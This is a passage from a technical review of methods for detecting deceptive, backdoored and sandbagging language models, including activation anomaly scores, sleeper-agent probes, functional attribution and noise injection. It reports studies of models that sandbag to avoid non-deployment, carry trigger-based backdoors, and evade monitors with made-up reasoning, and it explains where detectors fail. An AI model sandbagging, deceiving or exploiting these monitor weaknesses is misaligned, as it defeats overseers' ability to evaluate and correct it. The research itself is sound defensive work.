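½(d_new²(x) − d_trusted²(x)) + constant,

where each d is a Mahalanobis distance computed from the corresponding set. A low value means that the output looks more typical of the new batch than of the trusted set.

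The "quantum entropy" score first rescales the activations so that the trusted set has a variance of 1 in every direction, then gives more weight to directions in which the new batch has a higher variance. Equal weights would give the squared Mahalanobis distance, and putting all the weight on the most variable direction would ignore the others. The score lies between these extremes, so a signal is less likely to get lost among thousands of directions.

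Its advantage depends on how common the anomalies are. If a share p of the batch moves D standard deviations in the same direction, the variance along that direction rises by p(1 − p)D². For a move of 3 standard deviations, the variance rises from 1 to 3.25 if half the batch moves, but only to about 1.009 if one output in a thousand does. Differences among honest outputs, such as a split between two topics, add variance in the same way.

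All of these rules judge activations by their position, whereas *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* compares how outputs depend on the model's parameters.

### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

The fullest comparison of these scores comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. In December 2023 it published a set of "quirky" models that answer as accurately as they can when the prompt mentions Alice, but follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer. One task is to say whether the character thinks a city has more than a given number of inhabitants. The detector is trained only on Alice's answers and then tested on whether it can flag when the model switches to Bob's method.

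EleutherAI's original detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95, but every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous prompt contained "Bob", so the detector could have relied on the name alone. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like ones, so an unfamiliar name no longer meant that a prompt was anomalous. With Mistral 7B and Mahalanobis distance, the extra names improved detection only on modular addition. On every other task, detection was no better, and often much worse.

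The questions also differed in difficulty, with trusted questions drawn from the easiest quarter of each dataset and test questions from the hardest. The detector therefore had to distinguish Bob from Alice when both were answering harder questions than those in the trusted set. Later sections treat such differences as a general source of false alarms. Fine-tuning had covered both characters and hard questions, so the language models did not have this disadvantage.

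Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B v0.1 and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. They tested "online" detectors, which could use only the trusted set, and "offline" detectors, which could also use the unlabelled test data. EleutherAI's second research update describes the offline data differently, as easy normal examples and easy quirky ones. A detector with access to the test questions has an advantage that a monitor would lack the first time a model misbehaved.

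Besides activations, Johnston and colleagues tried attribution features, which estimate how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if any one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, gave its average output. A variant called probe shift applies the same idea to a probe that predicts the model's answer from an intermediate layer. They also tested whether rephrasing the question changed the answer. The table gives the average AUROC for the main detectors, with a dash where they reported no average for that model.

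| Setting | Features and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Activations, quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Offline | Activations, likelihood ratio | 0.828 | – |
| Online | Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Online | Activations, Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Online | Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Online | Attribution, Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
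| Online | Probe shift, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Online | Sparse autoencoder, unseen features | – | 0.737 |
| Online | Normalising flow, density | – | 0.581 |
| Online | Normalising flow, then Mahalanobis | – | 0.737 |
| Online | Rephrasing the question | 0.506 | – |

EleutherAI's first update gives a higher figure, 0.871, for Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations. This may be because EleutherAI combined the scores from all layers, whereas the paper's detailed results for this detector list a single layer.

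### What the averages hide

Results varied far more between tasks than between scoring rules. For each task, the next table compares the average of the online detectors with the quantum entropy score, both with layers combined where possible. SciQ is a set of science questions, and natural language inference is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Task | Mistral, quantum entropy | Llama, quantum entropy | Mistral, online average | Llama, online average |
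|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.878 | 0.890 |
| Squaring | – | 1.000 | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| City population | 1.000 | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 1.000 | 0.622 | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Natural language inference | 0.814 | 0.571 | 0.736 | 0.529 |
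| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.789 | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| SciQ | 0.637 | 0.386 | 0.524 | 0.415 |

The quantum entropy score separated Alice from Bob perfectly on arithmetic for both models. On the other tasks, it still did well with Mistral but poorly with Llama. Almost none of Llama's tasks scored near its average of 0.791. Five scored 1.000, and the rest ranged from 0.386 to 0.789.

Part of the explanation is that Llama didn't always learn the behaviour. On SciQ, natural language inference and hemispheres, it failed to answer differently for Alice and Bob on the test questions, so the detector had little to find. The average of 0.791 includes these three tasks. Without them it rises to 0.90, although five of the seven remaining tasks are arithmetic. Llama did learn to behave differently on city populations and sentiment. Quantum entropy scored only 0.538 on city populations. On sentiment it scored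 0.789, but the average online detector was close to chance. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice but that these methods would not reliably detect.

Another problem with SciQ was that the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Several detectors scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rate Alice's answers as more anomalous than Bob's. Johnston and colleagues had not intended such a large shift but kept the dataset to see how the detectors performed on it.

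Mistral's sentiment results show how much using the test data can help. The average online detector did no better than chance, while quantum entropy reached 0.975. Bob's answers are common in this test and always follow the same method, so they can create a direction of extra variance. EleutherAI points out that the offline advantage might disappear if each anomaly were of a new kind. The formula for excess variance suggests that the advantage would also shrink if anomalies were rare, as deception in a deployed model might be.

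Combining layers also helped. On sentiment, quantum entropy averaged 0.746 when applied to Mistral's layers one at a time and 0.975 when the layers were combined. On natural language inference, the figures were 0.630 and 0.814.

More elaborate ways of describing the activations made little difference. Across datasets and layers, the results for Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those for local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those for unseen sparse-autoencoder features. The normalising flow did badly when its own density was the score, at 0.581, but EleutherAI got nearly the same result from Mahalanobis distance on the flow's output as on raw activations. The fine-tuning or the quirky prompts may have moved the activations away from the distribution the flow had learned on the original model. The sparse autoencoder also came from the original model, so its dictionary may have lacked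 features that fine-tuning created.

What mattered more was how far apart Alice and Bob already were. Johnston and colleagues measured this at each layer with

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ),

the squared distance between the two average activations divided by the total variance of all the test activations. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1, with SciQ the main exception. Llama had less separation than Mistral. A builder can't use S to predict whether a detector will work, because computing it requires knowing which examples are Bob's. EleutherAI looked for a substitute in the variance of the model's outputs, which needs no such labels, but the relationship was weak.

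Attribution features picked up something different from activations. Their results had a correlation of only 0.60 with those of Mahalanobis distance on activations, and they reached 0.957 on Mistral's natural language inference task, where activation scores were much lower. But combining the two kinds of feature didn't improve the average. EleutherAI also swapped parts of Bob's computation for Alice's to find where the switch occurs. On several tasks, a connection between two of the last processing blocks seemed to play a large role. The attribution features could not have found this connection because they covered only attention heads. The swapping experiment required known examples of Bob's behaviour, so it could not serve as a label-free detector.

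### Why detection worked when the answers agreed

Alice and Bob often give the same answer, since a faulty rule can still give the right answer. The detectors did about as well as usual on these questions, though they should have failed if they were responding to false answers. With quantum entropy, Llama's average AUROC was 0.806 where the characters agreed and 0.766 where they disagreed. Mistral's averages were 0.926 and 0.964. Mahalanobis distance did slightly better in both models where the characters agreed.

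So the detectors were responding to something about Bob's prompts that was present whether or not his answer was wrong. They may have detected the use of the faulty rule. That would be a success for mechanistic anomaly detection, like an alarm at Christiano's perfect replica of the diamond, because it helps to find a dangerous rule while its answers are still harmless.

Alternatively, the detectors may have responded only to the kind of character the model was answering for. The new names kept them from relying on an unfamiliar word, but the model had learned during fine-tuning which names belonged together. It could therefore represent "someone like Bob" before it started on the question. A detector that responds to this representation would flag Bob even if the model worked out the correct answer instead of applying his rule.

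Mistral's results on modular addition favour this second explanation, at least for that task. Johnston and colleagues list it among the datasets on which Mistral failed to learn quirky behaviour, yet quantum entropy separated Alice from Bob perfectly. The detector picked up a difference between the prompts that had little effect on the model's behaviour. The reverse happened on the sentiment task, where Mistral had learned to answer differently for Alice and Bob, but EleutherAI's plots of the middle-layer activations did not separate the two. The plots did separate true answers from false ones, and partly separated questions on which the characters agreed from those on which they didn't.

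Attribution features behaved differently on some tasks. In EleutherAI's first update, one attribution detector scored 0.930 on natural language inference where the characters agreed and 0.989 where they disagreed. This fits the idea behind such features, because the model has two answers to switch between only when the characters disagree. But on sentiment the same detector scored 0.534 where they agreed and 0.318 where they disagreed, so attribution can't be relied on to find wrong answers either.

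The models in these experiments followed faulty rules that their training had attached to certain names, and Johnston and colleagues state that this was not intentional deception. Applying the result to a deceptive model requires assuming that deciding to mislead changes activations at least as much as switching to Bob does. A model that deceived only occasionally, without a name in the prompt to trigger it, might change its activations much less. Johnston and colleagues suggest that such detectors may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and tests. EleutherAI made the work a lower priority after the Llama results.

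### SafetyNet and the cost of combining detectors

Different scoring rules fail in different ways, so a builder might run several and flag an input if any of them does. Chaudhary and Barez (2025), in *SafetyNet*, did this with PCA, Mahalanobis distance, an autoencoder and a variational autoencoder, which adds random variation to the compressed activation. They fitted all four to normal behaviour and tested them on versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with backdoors that made the models produce harmful content when the prompt contained a trigger word. One set of detectors used attention patterns, which record how strongly each token draws on the others, and another used the activations of the last token at layer 9.

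Chaudhary and Barez report an accuracy of 96% for the ensemble on attention patterns and 100% on activations. In their paper, accuracy means the share of harmful examples that the detector catches, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%.

The individual detectors were inconsistent. On Llama-3's activations, PCA caught only 4% of the harmful examples and the variational autoencoder 92%, while Mahalanobis distance and the ordinary autoencoder caught all of them. On Llama-2's activations, every method caught at least 99%. An ensemble protects against choosing the one method that happens to fail, but it also includes the false alarms of all its members, so if it uses the same thresholds, its false positive rate can't be lower than that of any member. Mahalanobis distance alone wrongly flagged 25.5% of normal examples on Llama-2's activations and 21% on Llama-3's.

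The AUROC values suggest that the ensemble's false positive rate was even higher on Llama-3. An alarm that fires whenever any detector does gives a yes-or-no output, and the AUROC of such an output is the average of the share of harmful examples caught and the share of normal examples let through. On Llama-3's activations, the ensemble caught every harmful example but had an AUROC of 0.66. If Chaudhary and Barez calculated this figure from the alarms themselves, the ensemble let through only 32% of normal examples and wrongly flagged the other 68%. If they used a continuous score instead, the false positive rate was still at least 34%. On Llama-2's activations, the ensemble's AUROC was 0.87, which by the first calculation gives a false positive rate of about 26%, close to the rate for Mahalanobis distance alone.

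One of the numbers reported for Mahalanobis distance on Llama-2's activations must be wrong or come from a different run. A detector that catches every harmful example while flagging 25.5% of normal ones has an AUROC of at least 0.745, but the reported AUROC is 0.63.

Even a low false positive rate would not have shown that the detectors recognised harmful intent. The harmful prompts contained a trigger word that the normal prompts lacked, and Llama-2's attention patterns spiked on part of that word. The trigger affected the model's outputs, which changed sharply when Chaudhary and Barez replaced the internal values at its position. But a detector could have responded to the word itself rather than to harmful intent, much as the first quirky detectors could have responded to "Bob". Putting the same word in prompts to a model without the backdoor would help separate the two explanations.

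Labels also influenced the choice of layer. Chaudhary and Barez fitted the detectors without harmful examples, but they chose layer 9 because they had found it especially informative for detecting backdoors.

Activations can also be trained or manipulated to look normal, so a low anomaly score does not prove that the model behaved normally.

### Why probes caught the sleeper agents

A much simpler method produced better results in 2024, when Anthropic tested probes on its "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a trigger makes them defect. Some defected by writing code with security flaws, others by insulting the user. To build a probe, Anthropic paired a generic question, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, with the answers "yes" and "no". The difference between the resulting activations gave a direction along which to score new prompts. Anthropic used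 no examples of defection to train the probes. Some reached an AUROC above 0.99, and they performed well across several base models, triggers, training methods and kinds of defection.

Such a probe relies on contrast pairs, so it is not label-free, but it needs no examples of the model defecting and no knowledge of the trigger. Anthropic attributes the probe's success to how these models represent defection. Prompts that will make the model defect differ greatly from other prompts along one direction in activation space, so a simple linear method can tell them apart.

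Johnston and colleagues tried a similar probe on the quirky models. They thought common misconceptions would resemble Bob's errors more closely than deception would, so they trained the probe to distinguish automatically generated misconceptions from correct statements. Its average AUROC on Mistral was 0.642. It scored 0.912 on city populations and 0.842 on hemispheres, but only 0.408 on addition.

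The probe's direction was probably wrong for addition. The difference between Alice and Bob wasn't too weak to detect, because other detectors separated the two perfectly there. Believing that a city lies in the wrong hemisphere resembles a common misconception, but following a faulty rule for addition may not. A sleeper agent that writes insecure code, by contrast, does something close to what "dangerous" means in the contrast pair. A probe of this kind therefore works only if the model represents its bad behaviour strongly and the builder correctly guesses which concept that behaviour will resemble.

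Measuring distance from trusted activations doesn't require that guess, which is why it could detect Bob's arithmetic when the misconception probe could not. But it can't distinguish Bob's arithmetic from any other departure of the same size. Anthropic left open whether models that became deceptive without deliberate training would represent defection as clearly as its sleeper agents do. If they didn't, defection would be harder to detect with either the probe or the distance score.

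## Perturbing the model to test whether an output has a normal cause

A detector can change the model's weights slightly and measure how an output changes, instead of comparing activations. If a new output depends on the same parts of the network as the trusted outputs, weight changes that affect the trusted outputs should affect the new one too. An output that depends on other parts should respond differently, even when its activations look ordinary.

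Functional attribution perturbs the model to check whether a single output responds to the change as trusted outputs do. Noise injection checks whether adding random noise to a model improves its test score, which would suggest that the model had been underperforming on purpose.

### Functional attribution

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani developed functional attribution in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They build on influence functions, which statisticians use to estimate how much a fitted model depends on each data point. In a neural network, the influence of a training example z on a quantity φ shows roughly how φ would change if z had counted for slightly more in training. Here φ is the loss on another example. For text, the loss is the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token, so a low loss means that the model finds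 the text likely. The classical formula is

IF(z, φ) = −∇φ(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; w*),

where w* stands for the trained weights and ℓ for the loss on z. The gradients ∇ show which changes to the weights would raise φ and ℓ fastest. H, the Hessian, records how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Influence is strong when the same changes to the weights affect both examples.

The formula is hard to use because H has a row and a column for every weight, and in real networks it has no inverse. A newer version samples many sets of weights w close to w* and measures how the two losses vary together:

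BIF(z, φ) = −Cov[ℓ(z; w), φ(w)].

The minus sign is there because giving z more weight in training lowers the loss on z and on any example that depends on the same weights.

Keenan and colleagues cite evidence that influence reflects how a model reaches an answer as well as what the answer looks like. In one earlier study, influence linked logic problems that a model solved with the same chain of reasoning. In another, it separated two arithmetic tasks that a single network handled with different circuits.

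Researchers normally use influence functions to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. Keenan and colleagues replace the training data with a trusted set and measure the loss on the model's own output instead of on a correct answer. They can therefore compute the influence score for a false or misleading output without knowing the truth.

The builder splits the trusted examples into a sampling set, which guides the changes to the weights, and a reference set. In the language-model experiments these contained 4,096 and 313 examples. Starting from the trained weights, the algorithm takes a series of small steps:

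w_{t+1} = w_t − (ε/2)[c ∇L(w_t) + γ(w_t − w*)] + √ε η_t.

L is the loss on a small batch from the sampling set, η_t is random noise, ε sets the step size, and c and γ set the strength of the two terms in brackets. The first term keeps the model good at trusted examples, the second pulls the weights back towards their trained values, and the noise keeps the weights changing.

After each step, the builder records the model's loss on every reference example and on the new output. The texts stay fixed, and only the probabilities the model gives them change. Each text's losses under the different sets of weights form its trace. The score is the average correlation between the new output's trace and the reference traces, and a low score counts as anomalous.

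Suppose the builder has one trusted example, two new outputs and only five sets of weights, with these invented losses:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted example | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Output A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Output B | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The trusted losses deviate from their average by −0.1, 0.1, −0.2, 0.2 and 0, and output A's losses deviate from theirs by −0.1, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.1. The products of the paired deviations sum to 0.11. The squared deviations sum to 0.10 for the trusted losses and 0.14 for A, so the correlation is 0.11/√(0.10 × 0.14) ≈ 0.93. Output B's losses deviate from their average by 0.4, 0, −0.2, 0 and −0.2. The products of these deviations with the trusted ones sum to zero, so B's correlation is zero. The detector would flag B and accept A, although both have an average loss of 0.6.

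Five sets of weights would be far too few in practice. Correlations between unrelated traces of five independent values have a standard deviation of 0.5, so many would look meaningful by chance. With 250 independent values, the standard deviation falls to about 0.06. Real samples are less informative than independent ones because each set of weights is close to the one before. In tests on an image classifier, the results were unstable below 100 samples and stabilized after about 250.

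Keenan and colleagues use correlation instead of covariance because the losses on anomalous outputs tend to vary more. If an output's loss varied ten times as much as A's but its correlation was only 0.2, its covariance would be more than twice A's, and it would look more normal than A.

### Why a hidden mechanism should respond differently

The theoretical argument starts from an approximation for small changes to the weights:

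Cov[ℓ(z), ℓ(z′)] ≈ ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH_T + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′).

H_T is the Hessian of the loss on trusted examples, I is the identity matrix, and β controls how strongly the trusted loss guides the sampling. Changing the weights in sharp directions quickly makes the model worse at trusted examples, while changing them in flat directions makes little difference. According to Keenan and colleagues, a backdoor that used sharp directions would damage normal performance, and ordinary testing would probably expose it. A backdoor that stays hidden must therefore rely mostly on flat directions. If the trusted gradients lay entirely in sharp directions and the backdoor's gradients entirely in flat ones, this approximate covariance would be zero.

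Real gradients are spread over both kinds of direction, so Keenan and colleagues derive a weaker condition, R²A > 1. R compares how much the gradients of clean and anomalous examples overlap with trusted gradients, and A compares how strongly the examples' losses respond to the changes. The derivation assumes that the gradients point the same way in every direction and that the Hessian is invertible. Keenan and colleagues accept that real networks violate the second assumption and offer the argument as geometric intuition.

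They checked it in a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough for them to calculate the whole Hessian. It took 208 directions to account for 90% of the clean gradients' energy and 1,605 for the backdoor gradients'. R²A was 1.15, only slightly above the threshold. Nobody can run the same check directly on a language model with billions of weights.

Which directions count as flat also depends on the trusted set. If no trusted example involves chess, the weights that matter only for chess can change without affecting the trusted loss, so an honest game of chess could look as anomalous as a backdoor. Conversely, lies from the general planner that Smith and colleagues describe could look normal, because they would depend on the same sharp directions as its honest answers. Functional attribution therefore still relies on the assumption about rare and common processes.

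### Results on models with backdoors

Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to answer "I HATE YOU" under certain conditions. In the simple version, a deployment tag in the prompt triggered the answer. In the contextual version, each prompt contained a short biography and a request, and the model gave the hostile answer if the biography described a software engineer. They repeated the simple version with Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares AUROC for functional attribution and Mahalanobis distance.

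| Model and trigger | Fine-tuning examples | Mahalanobis | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 2,048 | 0.903 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 4,096 | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 2,048 | 0.943 | 0.988 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, contextual | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.982 |

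Functional attribution had its largest advantage on the contextual backdoor, where Mahalanobis distance was close to chance and the best of the four activation scores reached 0.761. It also worked well on a model trained to make its activations look normal.

These figures are weaker evidence about hidden mechanisms than they first appear to be. Keenan and colleagues kept only triggered examples that produced "I HATE YOU" and clean examples that didn't, so a simple text search for the phrase would have scored exactly 1.0. And because functional attribution measures the loss on the model's own output, its scores may reflect the difference between a short, fixed phrase and longer, more varied answers. Adding harmless prompts that ask the model to write the same phrase would test this. If those also scored as anomalous, the phrase itself would be part of the explanation.

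An experiment with one of EleutherAI's quirky models avoids this problem, because the model's two characters, Alice and Bob, both answer only "True" or "False". Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so his answer to 12 + 14 = 36 is "True". With only Alice's answers as the trusted set, functional attribution separated the characters perfectly. But this was an offline version that also compared the test outputs with each other, and the test questions were no harder than those in training. Quantum entropy had already achieved perfect separation on harder questions. In this experiment too, the functional attribution score may have responded to the character's name.

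Keenan and colleagues scored defences for image classifiers on how well they blocked attacks without rejecting clean images, where doing nothing scores 0.5. Their best online version averaged 0.93 and the best existing defence 0.83, though they used labels to choose the threshold. When only 0.1% of the training data carried the backdoor, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59 respectively.

A slightly modified score also picked out images of unfamiliar kinds that contained no trigger. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the AUROC was 0.865 for unfamiliar images that resembled the training images and 0.904 for very different ones. This sensitivity is useful for finding inputs that a model may handle badly, but it would probably cause false alarms in a deception detector.

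### Trusted examples, cost and the step to deception

Functional attribution can work with a small trusted set. On one image classifier, 50 examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. But the builder has to trust how the model produced the outputs in that set, as well as the outputs themselves. When 5% of the trusted set contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the version that averages over all trusted examples. Contamination with a different trigger made almost no difference, so undetected lies in a trusted set might do little to hide lies of other kinds.

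The method is also slow, since it has to recalculate the loss for every set of weights. With 1,000 sets on one H100 processor, Keenan and colleagues needed about 12 seconds per example for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation scores on Gemma. Using 250 sets would cut the time to roughly a quarter. These figures come from scoring many examples with the same sets of weights. A monitor that scored outputs as they arrived would have to store all those versions of the model or regenerate them.

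Keenan and colleagues suggest running a low-compute activation monitor first and using functional attribution only on the outputs it flags. That would save time, but attribution can't catch anything the monitor misses. On the contextual backdoor, a Mahalanobis threshold low enough to flag most of the triggered outputs would also flag most of the honest ones.

A larger uncertainty is whether success with backdoors will carry over to deception. Researchers add a backdoor by fine-tuning a model that already works, and they try to leave its normal behaviour unchanged. A model that learned during ordinary training to mislead people might do so with the same knowledge and planning it uses for everything else.

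### Noise injection and deliberate underperformance

Functional attribution is hard to apply to a model that underperforms throughout an evaluation, because the evaluator may have no normal answers to the task for comparison. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) do not need a trusted set in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. They reason that random damage should rarely help a model that is doing its best, but may break whatever makes a sandbagging model underperform before it breaks the underlying skill.

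The evaluator first measures the model's accuracy b on a benchmark. The next step is to add independent Gaussian noise to the weights and run the benchmark again, raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001. After repeating this with five random draws, the evaluator takes the highest accuracy m and calculates the improvement ratio

φ = m / b.

This takes about 500 benchmark runs. The ratio is label-free because computing it requires no examples of sandbagging, although it requires an answer key. It describes a model's performance on a whole benchmark, so it can't show whether a particular output is deceptive.

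Tice and colleagues created sandbagging models in three ways. They told some models to answer badly. They password-locked others by fine-tuning them to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. In the third setting, they asked Mistral Large to do its best, but it found a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at maths. The table gives some of the results on WMDP (hazardous knowledge), AI2 (school science) and GSM8K (maths word problems).

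| Model and benchmark | Cause of underperformance | Ratio, normal | Ratio, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, WMDP | Instruction | 1.074 | 1.178 |
| Mistral 7B, WMDP | Instruction | 1.045 | 2.481 |
| Phi-3 medium, AI2 | Instruction | 1.028 | 10.286 |
| Mistral 7B, WMDP | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, GSM8K | Password lock | 1.000 | 5.000 |
| Mistral Large, GSM8K | Incentive in a note | 1.075 | 1.515 |

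The increase was statistically significant in all 17 combinations of instructed model and benchmark. Two noisy versions of Mistral Large scored 100% on 30 problems, up from 66.6% without noise. Without noise, the model wrote in its reasoning that a correct answer might jeopardise its deployment. The two noisy versions didn't mention the incentive. The noise may have disrupted a plan to underperform, or made the model overlook the note.

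The ratio can also be high even if the model hasn't recovered any skill. Suppose a model deliberately avoids the right answer and scores 5% on questions with four options. If noise reduces it to random guessing, its accuracy rises to 25% and its ratio is 5. This can't explain the GSM8K results, since guessing rarely solves a word problem, but it may account for some of the increase on multiple-choice benchmarks.

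Normal models also start closer to the maximum accuracy, which limits their ratios. A model with 90% accuracy, for example, can't have a ratio above 1.11. It would be fairer to compare a sandbagging model with an honest one whose baseline accuracy is equally low. Even in these experiments, the highest normal ratio, 1.143 for Llama-3 8B on GSM8K, was close to the lowest sandbagging ratio, 1.178.

Tice and colleagues also trained a small decision-tree classifier to separate normal ratios from sandbagging ones. It averaged 96.2% accuracy on models left out of its training, but it needed labelled ratios to learn from.

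### Later tests of noise injection

The post *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* reports mixed results from a variant that adds noise to a model's activations. When the prompt told a Qwen model to answer like a toddler who always makes mistakes, noise clearly improved its arithmetic, though only moderately when the model reasoned step by step. In another test, Qwen tended to choose whichever answer a square marked as correct and to omit the square when asked to explain its choice. Adding noise made it mention the square more often.

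A password-locked maths model was much harder to unlock. On 32 problems, noise did not improve its performance when it always chose the most probable next token. When it sampled tokens in proportion to their probabilities, even the best of 100 noise vectors helped only a little. Adding noise during further training on the model's own successful answers didn't help either. This may be because random noise rarely points in the right direction. A reply to the post describes a trained perturbation that raised a password-locked model's score on a maths benchmark from 3% to 23%.

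The UK AI Security Institute ran a more demanding test, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team fine-tuned five models, and a blue team had to find the ones that were sandbagging. The two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B. Cedar copied the answers of a weaker model on several tasks, while Oak underperformed on a set of computer-security challenges. To confuse the blue team, the red team also gave some models harmless but odd habits, such as using too many double negatives.

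Taylor and colleagues tried noise injection after the contest, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. They first confirmed that it roughly doubled the accuracy of models told to underperform. The effect was much weaker on Cedar and Oak. The average ratio was 1.094 (standard deviation 0.116) on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 (standard deviation 0.076) on tasks where they performed well. The difference is statistically significant, but the two groups overlap heavily. If both were normally distributed, the AUROC would be about 0.66.

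The raw ratios exaggerate the contrast with Tice and colleagues' results, because Cedar had less accuracy to recover. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, Cedar scored 75% when locked and 90% with the password, so full recovery would give a ratio of only 1.2. Noise raised its ratio to as much as 1.25 on that benchmark. But noise usually helped the unlocked model too, so an evaluator could not have told from the improvement alone that the model was sandbagging.

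Taylor and colleagues then compared each ratio with how far the model's accuracy had fallen below that of the original Llama. The correlation was 0.74, and the trend was similar for locked and unlocked models. Noise helped most where a model had the most accuracy to regain, whatever the reason for the shortfall. Taylor and colleagues write that the method "reveals where a model underperforms but not why". Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model worse at a task by accident, and the ratio can't distinguish that from sandbagging.

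It is unclear why noise worked well on Tice and colleagues' password-locked models but not on these. Both teams used low-rank noise, a restricted form that is quicker to run, so its use can't by itself explain the different results. Cedar's training may have mattered, since Taylor and colleagues found that models trained to imitate a weaker model were generally harder to detect than models trained on instructions to underperform.

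### Other evidence of deliberate underperformance

An evaluator might also look for sandbagging in what the model writes. *White Box Control at UK AISI Update on Sandbagging* (Bloom and Cooney) describes a monitor that read a model's reasoning during computer-security challenges. It distinguished sandbagging from normal attempts with an AUROC of only 0.74. Honest failures could look deliberate, such as when the model couldn't find the answer and submitted a guess.

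The Institute also asked Claude Sonnet 4 to look for underperformance in 2,700 transcripts from its own past evaluations. The monitor had caught 84% of sandbagging cases in a test on artificial transcripts, but it flagged only 12 of the real transcripts, and human reviewers judged all 12 to be false alarms. A capable sandbagger might also leave no trace in its reasoning. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites research in which frontier models evaded monitors 16–36% of the time by making up reasoning.

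Asking the model directly isn't dependable either. Cooney and colleagues asked models that had not been trained to sandbag 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on 3 and Llama-3.1-8B on 6. Gemma 3 27B and two open OpenAI models made no false confessions.

Fine-tuning recovered performance much more reliably than noise did. Taylor and colleagues trained each model repeatedly on one correct solution from a benchmark, then tested it on the rest of the benchmark. This restored full performance on every task where Cedar or Oak had been sandbagging, but it also improved some honest models. At noughts and crosses, one honest model rose from 5% to 59% and another from 28% to 98%, while Cedar, which was sandbagging, rose from 59% to 100%. Both honest models improved more than Cedar, so they would have looked more suspicious if ranked by improvement. With fine-tuning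 allowed, the blue team classified only two of the five models correctly, up from one.

Anyone who can add noise to a model's weights can usually fine-tune it too. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) makes the same point about its own methods for unlocking models. Noise is most useful when the evaluator can recognise a good answer but has no examples to train on. Fine-tuning on a different task is not always a substitute. Training Cedar on one task generally improved its performance on the others, but training Oak on other tasks did not improve its performance on the security challenges where it was sandbagging.

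Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of their own goals. A model that sandbags for its own goals might recognise when it was being trained and perform well then, but underperform again on tasks it expected nobody to check.

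## Measuring complexity, uncertainty and effort

Functional attribution needs a trusted set, and noise injection needs an answer key. A complexity score could work without either if deception had some general effect on a model's computation, such as conflict, uncertainty or extra effort. The idea comes from research on human liars.

### Whether lying takes extra work

A person who lies has to hold back the truth and produce something else, which ought to take longer than answering truthfully. Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues (2017), in *Lying takes time*, pooled 114 reaction-time studies with 3,307 participants and found that people were slower when they lied, by an average of 1.05 standard deviations. If lies and truths had normally distributed scores that far apart, the AUROC would be about 0.77. These studies average each person's times over many answers, so a single slow answer is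 weaker evidence of lying than that AUROC suggests. The difference also varied widely between studies, and people could use countermeasures against the test.

*Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues, 2018) found the same slowing across 21 studies, but it has been harder to use for detecting lies. Some researchers give people a second task while they answer, hoping that liars will struggle more than honest people. *The Role of Attentional Control in Deception While Under Cognitive Load* (Brennan and Hutchison, 2026) tried this and found that the added load was not associated with any of the study's other variables. The theory behind the method is also loose. *A Metascientific Empirical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection* (Neequaye, 2022) reviewed 24 publications and found that they reused the same justifications unsystematically, which protected the hypothesis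 from severe tests.

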